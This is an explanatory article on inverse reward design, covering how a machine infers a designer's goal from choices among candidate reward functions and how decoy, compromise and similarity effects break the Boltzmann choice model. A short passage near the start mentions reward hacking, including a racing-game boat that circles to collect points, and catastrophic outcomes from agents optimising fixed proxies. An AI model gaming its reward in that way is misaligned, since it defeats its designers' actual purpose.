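# How the menu of candidate objectives biases what a machine infers from a designer's choice

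## How does a machine infer a goal from the objective a designer picks?

Reward learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how a machine can work out what a person wants when the person cannot write the goal down in full. The machine may learn from a demonstration, a correction, or a comparison between two pieces of behaviour. In one family of methods, it learns from a choice among goals. The designer picks the objective that would serve best from a short menu of candidates, and the machine treats the pick as evidence of the objective the designer really has in mind. To interpret the pick, the machine needs a model of how people choose. The usual model assumes that a designer's preference between two candidates stays the same whatever else is on the menu. Psychologists and marketing researchers have reported several ways in which human choices violate this assumption,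 and when they do, the make-up of the menu can distort what the machine infers about the designer.

### True rewards, proxy rewards and lava

A machine's objective is usually a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each action the machine might take or each situation it might reach. Planning or learning software then searches for the behaviour with the highest total. Many reward functions are weighted sums of features, the things that count towards the reward, and the designer sets the weights. For example, a mobile robot might gain points for reaching its target and lose a few for each patch of grass it crosses.

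Designers write and test a reward function on maps or in simulations, which make up the training environment. The machine later works in a deployment environment, which may contain things that nobody tested. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, and her robot, Rob. Alice expects Rob to meet grass lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. Rob then comes across lava. Because Alice never thought about lava, her reward function gives it an arbitrary score, and Rob may drive straight into it.

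Alice's true reward, the objective she wants Rob to pursue, includes a heavy penalty for lava. The function she wrote is only a proxy reward. The two agree about where Rob should go on the training maps, so testing there could not have exposed the difference. A similar gap lies behind reward hacking, where a machine collects reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The standard example is a boat in a racing game that circles on the spot to gather points and never finishes the race. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that optimises a proxy in place of a true reward too complex to codify. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed proxy brings about catastrophic outcomes.

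### Working backwards from the proxy

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that the machine should treat Alice's proxy as evidence of her goal rather than as the goal itself. She chose the proxy in a known setting because of what she wants. Inverse reward design is the problem of inferring the true reward from that choice.

To infer a goal from the objective that Alice, the designer, picks, Rob, the machine, needs an assumption about how she picks it. Inverse Reward Design assumes that a designer is more likely to pick a proxy objective the better the behaviour it produces in the training environment scores on the true reward. The proxy's weights need not resemble the true weights, because only Rob's behaviour on the maps Alice has affects that score.

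To put this in symbols, write p for a proxy and r for a possible true reward. Let V(p, r) be the average score, measured by r, of the behaviour that p produces in the training environment. A designer whose true reward is r then chooses p with probability

P(p | r) = exp(β · V(p, r)) / Z(r)

Z(r) = the sum of exp(β · V(q, r)) over every proxy q that the designer could have chosen

β represents the designer's reliability. At β = 0, the designer is equally likely to choose any proxy, whatever they want. As β grows, the designer becomes increasingly certain to choose the proxy that produces the best behaviour.

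This formula runs from the true reward to the choice, and the machine has to go the other way, since it sees p and not r. Bayes' rule reverses the direction:

P(r | p) ∝ P(p | r) × P(r)

P(r) is the prior, the probability the machine gives to r being the true reward before Alice chooses anything. The machine then raises or lowers the probability of each possible true reward according to how likely Alice's choice would be if that reward were the true one. The updated probabilities are the posterior.

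Suppose two possible true rewards differ only in that one penalizes lava and the other gives it no weight. The training map has no lava, so no proxy sends Rob onto any, and V(q, r) is the same under both rewards for every q. Alice's choice is therefore equally probable under both, and the posterior keeps their relative probability the same as in the prior. The machine ends up fairly certain about grass but still uncertain about lava, which is roughly what the evidence warrants.

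Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined the posterior with a cautious planner, which draws a sample of plausible true rewards and rates each possible move by the worst score that any of them gives it. They tested it on small grid maps, with 70% dirt and 30% grass in training and 5% lava added at test time. When Rob had a clean indicator for each type of terrain, he reliably stayed off the lava. In another version, two sensors agreed in training but disagreed about lava, and Rob headed for the target that both sensors recognised. Results were worse when Rob had to rely on a trained classifier that sometimes mistook lava for the target. The planner also avoids anything unfamiliar, even something good like a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would solve this problem.

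### Why the alternatives count as evidence

Z(r) makes the probabilities add up to one, but it also affects the inference because it changes from one r to the next. Suppose some possible true reward is high for nearly everything Rob could do. Alice's proxy does well by that standard, but so would every other proxy, so her choice is no reason to believe that this is what she wants. Dividing by Z(r) keeps that reward from seeming likely just because Alice's proxy does well by it.

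People reason like this in conversation. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" could have used the word. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw this comparison. The machine's conclusion likewise depends on the proxies Alice passed over, so the machine has to know what they were.

The original method only approximates the inference from proxy to goal. Alice writes her proxy freely, so the alternatives include every reward function she might have written, and the machine would have to solve a planning problem for each one before it could compute V. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used two approximations to avoid this. One replaces the full set with a random sample of proxies. The other compares Alice's proxy with all the routes possible on the training map, which in effect treats her as having demonstrated the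 resulting behaviour β times. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) warn in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that when the set of options is left implicit, nobody observes it, so the machine may get it wrong and infer a worse reward as a result.

### Putting the alternatives on a menu

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) removed this guesswork by letting the machine compose the menu. In each round, the machine shows the designer a small set of candidate objectives, and the designer picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment. The machine then updates its posterior with the formulas above and composes the next menu, aiming for the one whose answer it expects to be most informative. Z(r) is now a sum over a handful of known candidates, and the machine can work out beforehand how it would behave under each. In a variant, the designer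 sets the weights of one or a few features while the machine holds the others fixed. The software divides each range of weights into a few steps when it plans the question, so this variant also uses a menu, though a longer one.

Short menus are also useful because free choice shows only which candidate Alice considers best. If that candidate is missing from the menu, she has to compare others she would never have chosen freely, and those comparisons give information that free choice doesn't. With a perfectly reliable designer, enough two-candidate menus would reveal a complete ranking of the proxies.

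Mindermann and colleagues illustrate the point with a program that buys plane tickets. Alice likes cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She first designs the reward by trial and error. When she penalises price alone, the program chooses a $6 flight. She sees that the $7 nonstop flight is better, adds a penalty of 5 for each stop, and gets the $7 flight. She thinks the job is done. She never considered overnight flights, because the program never wrongly picked one, and the next time it buys her a cheap overnight ticket that she would have paid to avoid. Inverse reward design alone helps little here, because her finished proxy shows only that the $7 flight was the best in the training set, which is compatible with almost any preference about overnight flights.

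The machine asks Alice to choose between two candidate objectives, one that would book the $6 overnight flight and one that would book an $8 daytime flight. She would take neither flight if she had the full list. She picks the candidate that books the $8 flight, since the extra $2 is less than the $3 she would pay for a night in bed. Her pick is evidence that she would pay more than $2 to avoid an overnight flight, but it does not show that the amount is $3.

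The arithmetic is short enough to do in full. Let c be the number of dollars Alice would pay to avoid an overnight flight, and suppose that the two flights differ only in price and hour. The overnight flight is then worth −6 − c to her and the daytime flight −8, so

P(picks the $8 flight | c) = exp(−8β) / [exp(−8β) + exp(−(6 + c)β)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(c − 2))]

The numerator of the first fraction, exp(−8β), does not contain c, so Alice's pick gives information about c only through the denominator, specifically through the term for the flight she turned down. If the menu had paired the $8 flight with a $9 daytime flight, the same pick would have given no information about overnight flights.

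Suppose the machine initially assigns equal probability to c being 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and β is 1 per dollar. After the first pick, it shows Alice a second menu with the $6 overnight flight and a $10 daytime flight. This time she takes the overnight flight, because she would not pay an extra $4 to fly during the day.

| Dollars Alice would pay (c) | Before any pick | Chance of picking $8 daytime over $6 overnight | After the first pick | After both picks |
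|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 11.9% | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 26.9% | 10.8% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 20% | 50.0% | 20.0% | 24.6% |
| 3 | 20% | 73.1% | 29.2% | 29.9% |
| 4 | 20% | 88.1% | 35.2% | 24.6% |

After one pick, the machine rates the largest value as most likely, because the more Alice dislikes overnight flights, the more predictable her pick becomes. Her pick from the second menu lowers the estimate and makes $3 the most likely value by a small margin. Picks from further menus would make the estimate more precise.

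Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on a navigation task and on simulated shopping problems with 100 flights and 20 features each. Menus often had five candidates. The method lost less true reward in new environments than inverse reward design did. A simulated designer made the choices using the same formula the machine assumed, with the same β of 0.5, so the experiments could not test whether people choose that way.

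### What came after

The method comes from the 2017 and 2018 papers, and other papers build on it. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy for each training environment and multiplied the resulting likelihoods together. In their main user studies, this cut the time people needed by 51.4% on average, compared with writing one reward function for all the environments. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) extends the menu method. Jeon and colleagues showed that one formula covers many kinds of feedback, provided that someone specifies the options in each case. For a comparison, the options are two pieces of behaviour; for an off switch, they are pressing it and leaving it alone; and for a proxy reward, they are all the proxies the designer might have picked.

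Since 2025, researchers seem to have cited inverse reward design more than they have extended it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) both cite it, for example. Related work continues under other names. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also starts with a proxy that a person wrote, but corrects it using the person's preferences between pieces of behaviour. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) help non-experts turn a task description into a weighted sum of features, and fit the weights by asking for preferences.

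The larger change in practice is that language models now write the candidates. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a system that has a language model write a batch of reward functions for a racing game, then trains a driving agent on each one it keeps. A second model, which can process video, compares the agents two at a time. A person comments only on the winner, and the system includes those comments in its next request for reward functions. There are now enough such systems that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) offers a common benchmark for them. A machine can therefore fill a menu with plausible candidates with very little effort, although none of these systems does inverse reward design.

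### The choice rule underneath

The formula for P(p | r) is a case of the Boltzmann choice rule, under which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its value). *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) calls this rule the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, the field that trains machines by reward. Its two-option form, the Bradley-Terry model, is also the usual way to turn human comparisons into a reward signal for language models. Choices determine only the product of β and the scale of the rewards, so β in the flight example had to be given as "1 per dollar". Counting in cents would divide it by a hundred.

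The rule goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who in the 1950s proposed what is now known as Luce's choice axiom. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, state it like this. Take a menu A, a smaller menu B made up of some of its options, and an option a in B. Then

p(a, A) = p(a, B) × p(B, A)

Under Luce's choice axiom, the chance of picking option a from the full menu equals the chance that the pick falls in a subset B containing a, times the chance of picking a when B is the whole menu. Luce proved that if either option in any pair has some chance of being picked, the axiom holds exactly when every option x has a fixed number α(x) and people choose x with probability proportional to exp(α(x)). The Boltzmann rule also sets α(x) to β times the option's value.

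The axiom is equivalent to a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA: the odds of choosing one option over another do not change when other options join or leave the menu. For the Boltzmann rule the proof takes two lines. Let v(a) and v(b) be the values of two options, and Z the sum over the whole menu:

P(a) / P(b) = [exp(β · v(a)) / Z] / [exp(β · v(b)) / Z]

= exp(β · (v(a) − v(b)))

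Z cancels, and it was the only term that included the other options. So if Alice favours the daytime candidate over the overnight one by odds of e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, she must favour it by the same odds on a menu of five or fifty.

A weaker property, regularity, requires only that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. The Boltzmann rule satisfies it too, since a new option makes Z larger and every old option's share smaller. But a choice rule can satisfy regularity and still violate IIA. Suppose people split evenly between two candidates, and after a third arrives the shares are 50%, 25% and 25%. Neither original candidate's share has risen, so regularity holds, but the odds between them have moved from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates IIA. If the shares had become 60%, 30% and 10%, regularity would have failed as well, because the first candidate's share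 would have risen.

There is a good case for IIA as a standard for choosing well. Luce recommended his axiom as a "canon of probabilistic rationality", and Pitis derives the Boltzmann rule from IIA together with other conditions on how an artificial agent should choose. Pitis is explicit that this use is prescriptive. But a machine that learns from Alice's picks needs the rule as a description of how she chooses, and using it that way means assuming something substantive about her mistakes. Pitis recounts a theorem that Yellott proved in 1977 about a chooser who perceives the value of each option with some random error and takes whichever option looks best. If the errors are independent and follow the same distribution, and there are three or more options, IIA holds only if that distribution is the Gumbel, a particular bell-like curve. This model excludes errors that depend on how the options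 compare with one another.

A single menu of two options is not enough to test this assumption, because it has no third option that could shift the odds between them. With three or more options, the assumption can be tested by Pitis's method, which is to keep two options fixed, add or remove others, and check whether the log odds between the two change.

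## What are the decoy, compromise and similarity effects?

Psychologists and marketing researchers have run many tests of this kind since the 1970s, and most of the work concerns three patterns. In the decoy effect, people choose an option more often after another that is plainly worse than it is added. In the compromise effect, an option's relative share rises when an added extreme option makes it the middle one. In the similarity effect, an added option tends to take choices mostly from the option it resembles.

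Researchers usually give each option two attributes and treat it as a point on a graph, so that "worse", "middle" and "resembles" describe positions. For the flights that Alice's program might book, the attributes can be price and departure hour. One flight dominates another if it is at least as good on both attributes and better on at least one. The $6 overnight flight dominates a $7 overnight flight. Neither the $6 overnight flight nor the $8 daytime flight dominates the other, so choosing between them requires trading price against departure hour. Alice picks candidate objectives rather than flights, but each candidate in these examples would book a single flight, so that flight can represent the candidate.

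### The decoy effect

Suppose the menu has one candidate that would book a $6 overnight flight and another that would book an $8 daytime flight, and the machine adds a third that would book a $7 overnight flight. Alice has no reason to pick the $7 flight, because the $6 flight is at the same hour and costs a dollar less. The $8 flight doesn't dominate the $7 one, because it costs more. The $7 flight is called the decoy, the $6 flight the target, and the $8 flight the competitor. If the decoy effect (also called the attraction effect) applies to Alice, adding the $7 flight makes her more likely to take the $6 one.

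Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film, each described by two attributes. In one version of the beer question, the target was a six-pack that cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100. The competitor cost $2.60 and was rated 70. A typical decoy cost $1.80 and was rated 40. Other groups of students saw decoys that favoured the other beer.

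Adding a decoy raised the target's share by about 9 percentage points on average, although only about 2% of choices went to the decoy itself. The target's share rose in 18 of the 24 combinations of product, target and decoy position. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. Ninety-three of the students also answered the questions again two weeks later, without the decoys. Among them, the target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it, a difference of only 3 points. Huber and colleagues attributed this smaller effect to students repeating their earlier answers. A machine that shows the same designer one menu after another is closer to the second comparison than the first.

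The position of the decoy mattered too. Decoys that were worse than the target on its weak attribute (the $1.80 beer with a rating of 40, for example) raised the target's share by 13 points. Decoys that were worse on its strong attribute raised it by only 4 points, which was not statistically significant. The $7 overnight flight is the second kind, since price is the $6 flight's strong attribute. A $9 daytime flight would be the first kind, with the $8 daytime flight as its target.

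A later experiment did not reproduce that ordering, so it would be unwise to rely on it. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, gave 372 marketing students choices that included beers and cars with decoys. Without a decoy, 31% chose a $1.90 beer and 69% chose a higher-quality $2.80 beer. With a $2.20 decoy of the same quality as the cheap beer, 43% chose the cheap beer and 55% chose the expensive one. That decoy has the same form as the $7 overnight flight, and it worked about as well as the decoy for the expensive beer.

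Shares are awkward to compare when the starting points differ, so it helps to use the scale on which the Boltzmann rule works. For two options a and b, write

log odds of a over b = β · (v(a) − v(b)) + δ

Here δ is the context shift, the change in the log odds that the rest of the menu causes. Under the Boltzmann rule, it is always zero. For the cheap beer, the decoy moved the odds from 31:69 to 43:55, so δ is about 0.55. Across all four targets in Simonson's beer and car questions, δ ranges from 0.55, which multiplies the odds by 1.7, to 1.08, which nearly triples them.

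Dominated options cause a second problem for the Boltzmann rule, even when they don't shift choices between the target and the competitor. With β at 1 per dollar, the rule predicts that Alice would choose the $7 overnight flight over the $6 overnight flight 27% of the time. It gives her the same chance of choosing the $6 overnight flight over the $8 daytime one, because in both cases the better flight is worth a dollar more to her. But to choose between the overnight flights she only has to notice that $7 is more than $6, whereas to choose between the overnight and daytime flights she has to weigh sleep against money. Huber and colleagues point out that if people never choose the decoy over the target, it must lie infinitely far below the target on any single scale of value, yet only finitely far from a competitor that it sometimes beats. Luce avoided this by restricting his model to menus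 without dominated options. A machine that generates its own menus would have to exclude such options deliberately.

### The compromise effect

Now suppose that later flights cost more. One candidate objective leads to a $6 flight at 4 a.m. and another to an $8 flight at 7 a.m., and Alice prefers to leave later in the morning. If the machine adds a $10 flight at 10 a.m., the $8 flight becomes the middle option. If it instead adds a $4 flight at 1 a.m., the $6 flight becomes the middle option. The compromise effect would raise the odds of choosing the $8 flight over the $6 one in the first case and lower them in the second.

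These flights lie on a straight line, with three more hours of sleep for every $2. That has an odd consequence for a machine that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of features. Let h be the number of dollars that three hours are worth to Alice. If h is more than 2 she should take the $10 flight, and if it is less than 2 she should take the $6 flight. If it is exactly 2 she should not care. There is no value of h at which the $8 flight is the single best choice. The Boltzmann rule gives

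P(middle flight | h) = 1 / [1 + exp(β(h − 2)) + exp(−β(h − 2))]

which can never exceed one third. A learner that takes such a rule for granted can explain a run of middle picks only by supposing that Alice values three hours at almost exactly $2, or that she is choosing at random.

People pick an option more often when it is in the middle of the menu. One of Simonson's menus offered a calculator with 16 functions and a 3% chance of needing repair within two years, one with 24 functions and a 5% chance, and one with 32 functions and a 7% chance. The shares were 26%, 45% and 29%. These shares alone don't prove a context effect, because the step from 16 functions to 24 may be worth more than the step from 24 to 32, which would make the middle calculator the best buy for many people. So Simonson also tested a menu with the 16-function calculator in the middle, and its share rose from 26% to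 48%. Over 11 such comparisons, options gained an average of 17.5 percentage points from being in the middle, and nine of the gains were statistically significant.

His neatest test asked students to choose between a battery that lasted 12 hours with a 2% risk of corrosion and one that lasted 14 hours with a 4% risk. The page also listed a third battery, marked as unavailable. The 12-hour battery was chosen by 66% of students when the third was a 10-hour battery with no risk of corrosion, and by 40% when it was a 16-hour battery with a 6% risk. Nobody could take the third battery, so it can't have drawn choices away from the other two, but the odds of choosing the 12-hour battery over the 14-hour one still changed almost threefold, which is a difference of 1.07 in δ in the formula above.

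### The similarity effect

The similarity effect is the oldest of the three. The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed it in 1972 as a hypothesis about an individual's choices. Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues state it precisely in *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects* and repeat his example of a shopper choosing among three records, two of the same Beethoven symphony and one of a Debussy suite. A shopper in the mood for Beethoven can pick either recording of the symphony, so adding the second should take choices mainly from the first and leave Debussy's share roughly unchanged.

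If x and y are the similar options and z is the different one, the hypothesis is that

p(x, {x, z}) > p(x, {x, y, z}) / [p(x, {x, y, z}) + p(z, {x, y, z})]

In words, adding y to the menu reduces x's share of the choices that go to x or z. Tversky expected the same to hold with x and y swapped. He tested the idea on people who made the same choices many times, with the constant odds of Luce's model as the rival hypothesis. Davis-Stober and colleagues read his data as mostly supporting the effect in one direction at a time, not in both.

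Suppose Alice is also offered a $5.50 overnight flight that leaves an hour later than the $6 one, and the lower price makes up for the later departure, so she likes both overnight flights equally. With only the original two flights, and a night in bed worth $3 to her, she chooses the daytime flight 73% of the time. Under the Boltzmann rule, adding the third flight reduces the shares of the other two in proportion, leaving 58% for the daytime flight and 21% for each overnight flight. If adding it only reduces the share of the other overnight flight, the daytime flight keeps its 73% and the overnight flights get about 13% each. The odds of choosing the daytime flight over the $6 flight then double from 2.7 to 5.4, and a learner that assumes constant odds will overestimate how much Alice dislikes overnight flights.

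Tversky explained the effect with a model called elimination by aspects. The lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* give its steps. Each option is a bundle of aspects. The person picks an aspect at random, with stronger aspects more likely to be picked, and drops every option that lacks it. They repeat this with other aspects until one option remains. Alice might start with "by day", which leaves only the $8 flight, or with "cheap", which leaves the two overnight flights, so she needs another aspect to choose between them.

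The model also avoids the problem with dominated options. In the slides' example, a person is evenly torn between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome. Offered Paris or Paris plus a dollar, they always take the extra dollar, because it is the only aspect that differs. Offered Paris plus a dollar or Rome, they are still evenly torn, and no version of the Boltzmann rule can produce both results.

### What the effects break, and in whom

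All three effects violate IIA, since each is a change in the odds between two options that stay on the menu. They differ in whether they also violate regularity, a weaker property.

| Effect | Starting pair | Added flight | Whose odds rise | Does it violate regularity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | $6 overnight, $8 daytime | $7 overnight | $6 overnight | Yes, if the target's own share rises |
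| Compromise | $6 at 4 a.m., $8 at 7 a.m. | $10 at 10 a.m. | $8 at 7 a.m. | Only if the middle flight's own share rises |
| Similarity | $6 overnight, $8 daytime | $5.50 overnight, an hour later | $8 daytime | Not necessarily |

The decoy effect attracted attention because it violates regularity, which Luce could still describe in 1977 as the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had refuted. The similarity effect had not refuted it, because the odds can shift towards the dissimilar option without any rise in that option's own share. Elimination by aspects always obeys regularity, so it cannot produce a decoy effect.

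Davis-Stober and colleagues warn that many experiments compare two menus of three options and never use a two-option menu. The first menu has a decoy for one option and the second has a decoy for the other, or the two menus add extreme options at opposite ends, as Simonson did. A change in the odds between two such menus refutes IIA but is compatible with regularity. A failure of IIA is enough to spoil the inference of a machine that uses the Boltzmann rule.

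They also show that a pattern in a group's choices may not hold for any of its members. Suppose half the group will fly only by day, and the other half want a cheap flight and don't mind which. With one overnight flight on the menu, the group splits 50:50. With two, the daytime flight gets 50% and each overnight flight gets 25%. The group shows a similarity effect, yet no member has changed their mind about the $6 flight against the $8 one. A designer is one person, so a similarity effect in market shares is poor evidence that she will show one. A decoy effect in a group is better evidence about individuals, because the group's probability of choosing the target can rise only if it rises for some members.

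A machine also can't predict from a menu's layout which effect will occur. The $7 and $5.50 flights are both overnight flights close to the $6 one, but the $7 flight should help the $6 flight and the $5.50 flight should hurt it, because the $6 flight dominates only the $7 one. An option can also be both the middle one and close to one of its neighbours, in which case the compromise effect should help it and the similarity effect should hurt it.

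### Comparisons between close options

Huber and colleagues listed several possible causes of the decoy effect. One was that a decoy widens the range of an attribute, which makes the competitor's advantage on that attribute look smaller. Their data suggest that this doesn't fully explain the effect, because decoys that widened the range further worked no better. Another possible cause was that people compare options two at a time, and the target benefits from easily beating the decoy. Most current models develop this second idea.

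A leading model of these effects is the multiattribute linear ballistic accumulator. *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its central mechanism. A person compares each option with every other, attribute by attribute, and adds up the advantages and disadvantages. The closer two options are on an attribute, the more attention the person gives that comparison and the more it counts.

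A simplified version shows how much depends on the attention. In it, each flight gets one point for every dollar it costs below $10, and the daytime flight gets two points for its hour. The $6 overnight flight has 4 points for price and 0 for hour, the $8 daytime flight has 2 and 2, and the $7 overnight flight has 3 and 0. A person with these scores is indifferent between the first two. A comparison counts in full when two flights have the same score on an attribute, half when they are one point apart, and a quarter when they are two points apart.

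| Flight | Against $6 overnight | Against $8 daytime | Against $7 overnight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 overnight | | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $8 daytime | −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 | | −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 | 0 |
| $7 overnight | −0.5 + 0 = −0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | | −0.5 |

In each cell the first number is for price and the second for hour. The comparisons between the $6 and $8 flights cancel out, as they should. Against the decoy, the $6 flight has a small advantage in price that gets a lot of attention. The $8 flight has a larger advantage in hour, but it gets less attention and is canceled by a small disadvantage in price. The $6 flight therefore ends up with the higher score. If every comparison counted in full, both flights would beat the decoy by one point and stay tied, so the uneven attention produces the entire effect in this example.

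The model then turns the totals into a choice through a race between accumulators, one for each option. Each accumulator fills at a rate that depends on its option's total, with some random variation, and the person chooses the option whose accumulator fills first. The simplified version does not produce the compromise or similarity effect, and the full model needs further parameters to produce them.

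*The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) uses an even simpler scheme, which selects the option with the most pairwise wins. The target beats the decoy. If the competitor and the decoy tie, the target has one more win than the competitor and is chosen. If the competitor also beats the decoy, the target loses that advantage. In the paper's experiments, people judged the sizes of shapes. Star-like shapes, for which the target beat the decoy much more clearly than the competitor did, produced a decoy effect. Rectangles in the same triangular layout, where the difference was smaller, produced none overall.

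If Alice compares flights on price and then on hour, the $8 flight and the $7 overnight flight each win one comparison. If she first converts everything into dollars, the overnight flight costs her $10, counting $3 for the lost night, and the $8 flight is clearly better. A decoy may therefore have no effect on a designer who judges candidates by a single overall score.

Simonson offered a different kind of explanation, that people who are unsure what they want look for a reason to choose one option. "It's better than that one" is a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. The decoy effect was stronger among students he had told that the class would evaluate their choices and that they might have to justify them. The compromise effect was also stronger among such students in his pilot study, but not in his main study. He also had 21 graduate students think aloud while choosing. Those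 who took a middle option talked for longer, mentioned more often that the decision was hard, and mostly said they chose the option because it was in the middle. Another group of students thought that choosing the middle was less likely to attract criticism, though some of them also called people who do it "wishy washy".

On accounts like these, δ is a distortion that arises from how a person compares the options in front of them, so a different menu would have produced a different δ from the same person with the same goal. The learner then has to estimate δ and remove it. *Learning Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2019) shows one way to write δ down. Each option's score is its own value, which is the only part that reflects what the person wants, plus the average of adjustments for each of the other options on the menu.

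### Could the effects be sensible?

Several researchers have argued that a well-designed decision-maker would show context effects too. The best-known argument, from Howes and colleagues in 2016, starts from the fact that people have only a noisy estimate of how much each option is worth to them. They can often see more reliably which of two options is better on some attribute. A person who combines these comparisons with the estimates will choose better on average than one who uses the estimates alone, and combining them produces context effects.

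Comparing an option with an inferior one can be informative. Suppose three options have values drawn at random between 0 and 1, and Alice doesn't know any of the values. Each option has an expected value of 1/2. She then learns that the first is better than the third, but learns nothing about the second. The expected value of the first rises to 2/3, because it is the better of two random draws, while the second stays at 1/2. She should therefore choose the first, and she is right to let the third option influence her even though she doesn't intend to choose it.

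If this is what designers do, the shift should be largest when they are least sure of their estimates, and it should vanish when they can work out exactly what each candidate is worth. The context effect would then carry information about how the designer forms a judgement. A learner that subtracted an average δ would lose that information and overcorrect the choices of a designer who was sure of her estimates.

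People may also use the menu to learn about the world outside it. If Alice doesn't know what flights usually cost and most of the fares on the menu are around $7, she may conclude that $10 is expensive. If the fares run from $6 to $10, she may conclude that $8 is normal. Huber and colleagues also suggested that students may have taken an option's presence on the menu as a sign that it was popular. There is some evidence for this kind of account, since Simonson reports that the decoy effect weakened, but did not disappear, when other researchers explained the attribute values at more length. But his own questions stated the range of each attribute across all brands on the market, so students didn't need to guess it from the menu, and he still found strong effects. Learning about the market is therefore probably at most part of the explanation.

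Both rational accounts depend on where the menu came from. In the example with random values, learning that the first option beat the third was useful because the third was an independent draw. If somebody had made the third option by copying the first and adding a dollar to its price, the first would have been certain to beat it, and the first's expected value would still be 1/2. Inferences about what is normal also depend on the menu's source. A shop's shelves reflect what other people buy, but when a machine composes the menu, the range of prices may reflect only the machine's search for an informative question. Alice might then use the menu to learn about flights while the machine uses her pick to learn about her, and some of what it inferred would be a result of its own choice of candidates.

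## How well has the decoy effect replicated?

For about thirty years after the first experiments, the decoy effect looked like one of the safest findings in consumer research. Researchers reported it in choices among job candidates, medicines, apartments and romantic partners, and a few reported it in honeybees and slime moulds. The August 2014 issue of the *Journal of Marketing Research* included two papers reporting dozens of mostly failed attempts to produce the effect, along with two sharp replies. Larger experiments have since reproduced it for products described by numbers or bar charts, though it is usually smaller than in the early work. When people taste the products, see photographs of them or make real purchases, the effect is often tiny or absent. In some experiments, adding the decoy made people less likely to choose the target.

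### The 2014 dispute

Frederick, Lee and Baskin pointed out in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014) that nearly all the early experiments described each option with a pair of numbers. A toaster oven, for example, might be rated 7.2 for durability and 5.5 for ease of cleaning. People shopping for a television usually judge picture quality by looking at the screens rather than by comparing ratings such as 7.3 and 8.8.

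Frederick and colleagues ran 38 studies to test whether the decoy effect depends on describing options with numbers. In 19 of them, people could taste, see or otherwise judge at least one attribute without a number. The participants included students in the United States and Asia and picnickers at a Fourth of July celebration, and each study had between 68 and 681 people. Some chose between two options, and others chose from the same two plus a decoy. The options included popcorn, hotel rooms in photographs, and DVDs. The decoy for *The Terminator*, for example, was *Hercules in New York*, a much worse film with the same star. In none of the 19 studies did the decoy significantly increase the share of people choosing the option it was meant to favor. In one study, people tasted cherry, grape and half-strength grape Kool-Aid. Adding the half-strength grape cut the share choosing normal grape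 from 53% to 39%, a fall just short of statistical significance.

A drink differs from a table of numbers in many ways, so the more informative experiments kept the options the same and changed only how people saw them. In one, 791 people considered a 73% chance of winning $12 and a 28% chance of winning $33. The decoy was a 28% chance of winning $30. When the probabilities appeared as numbers, the decoy raised the share of people choosing the $33 gamble from 21% to 37%, a context shift (δ) of about 0.8. When they appeared as the shaded part of a wheel, the share went from 34% to 35%. People in a similar study read the wheels fairly accurately, estimating the two chances at 71% and 28% on average. Hardly anyone chose the decoy in either version, so people seem to have noticed that $30 is less than $33.

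Televisions gave much the same result. When picture quality was given as a rating, adding a decoy set that was $11 cheaper and far worse raised the target's share from 33% to 57%. When a photograph showed the picture quality, the same decoy lowered the target's share from 53% to 35%. Frederick and colleagues repeated the study with about 4,000 web users and corrected for those who seemed to be clicking at random. The decoy again raised the target's share with ratings, but it made no difference with photographs.

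One possible reason is that numbers let people calculate the exchange rate between two attributes, such as price and fuel economy. For example, three cars might get 25, 35 and 36 miles per gallon and cost $25,000, $35,000 and $42,000. Moving from the cheapest car to the middle one costs $1,000 for each extra mile per gallon, and moving from the middle car to the most expensive costs $7,000. That makes the middle car look like a bargain, but people can't make this calculation from a photograph. If this were the whole explanation, the effect should return when people put their own numbers on what they see. Frederick and colleagues tested this by asking some participants to estimate the probabilities, or rate the pictures, before they chose. There was still no effect with the gambles. With the televisions, the decoy had a small effect, raising the target's share from 34% to 41%.

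The decoy worked in four of the five comparisons that used only numbers, in two of the five that added pictures or words to the numbers, and in none of the 27 in which people could judge an attribute directly.

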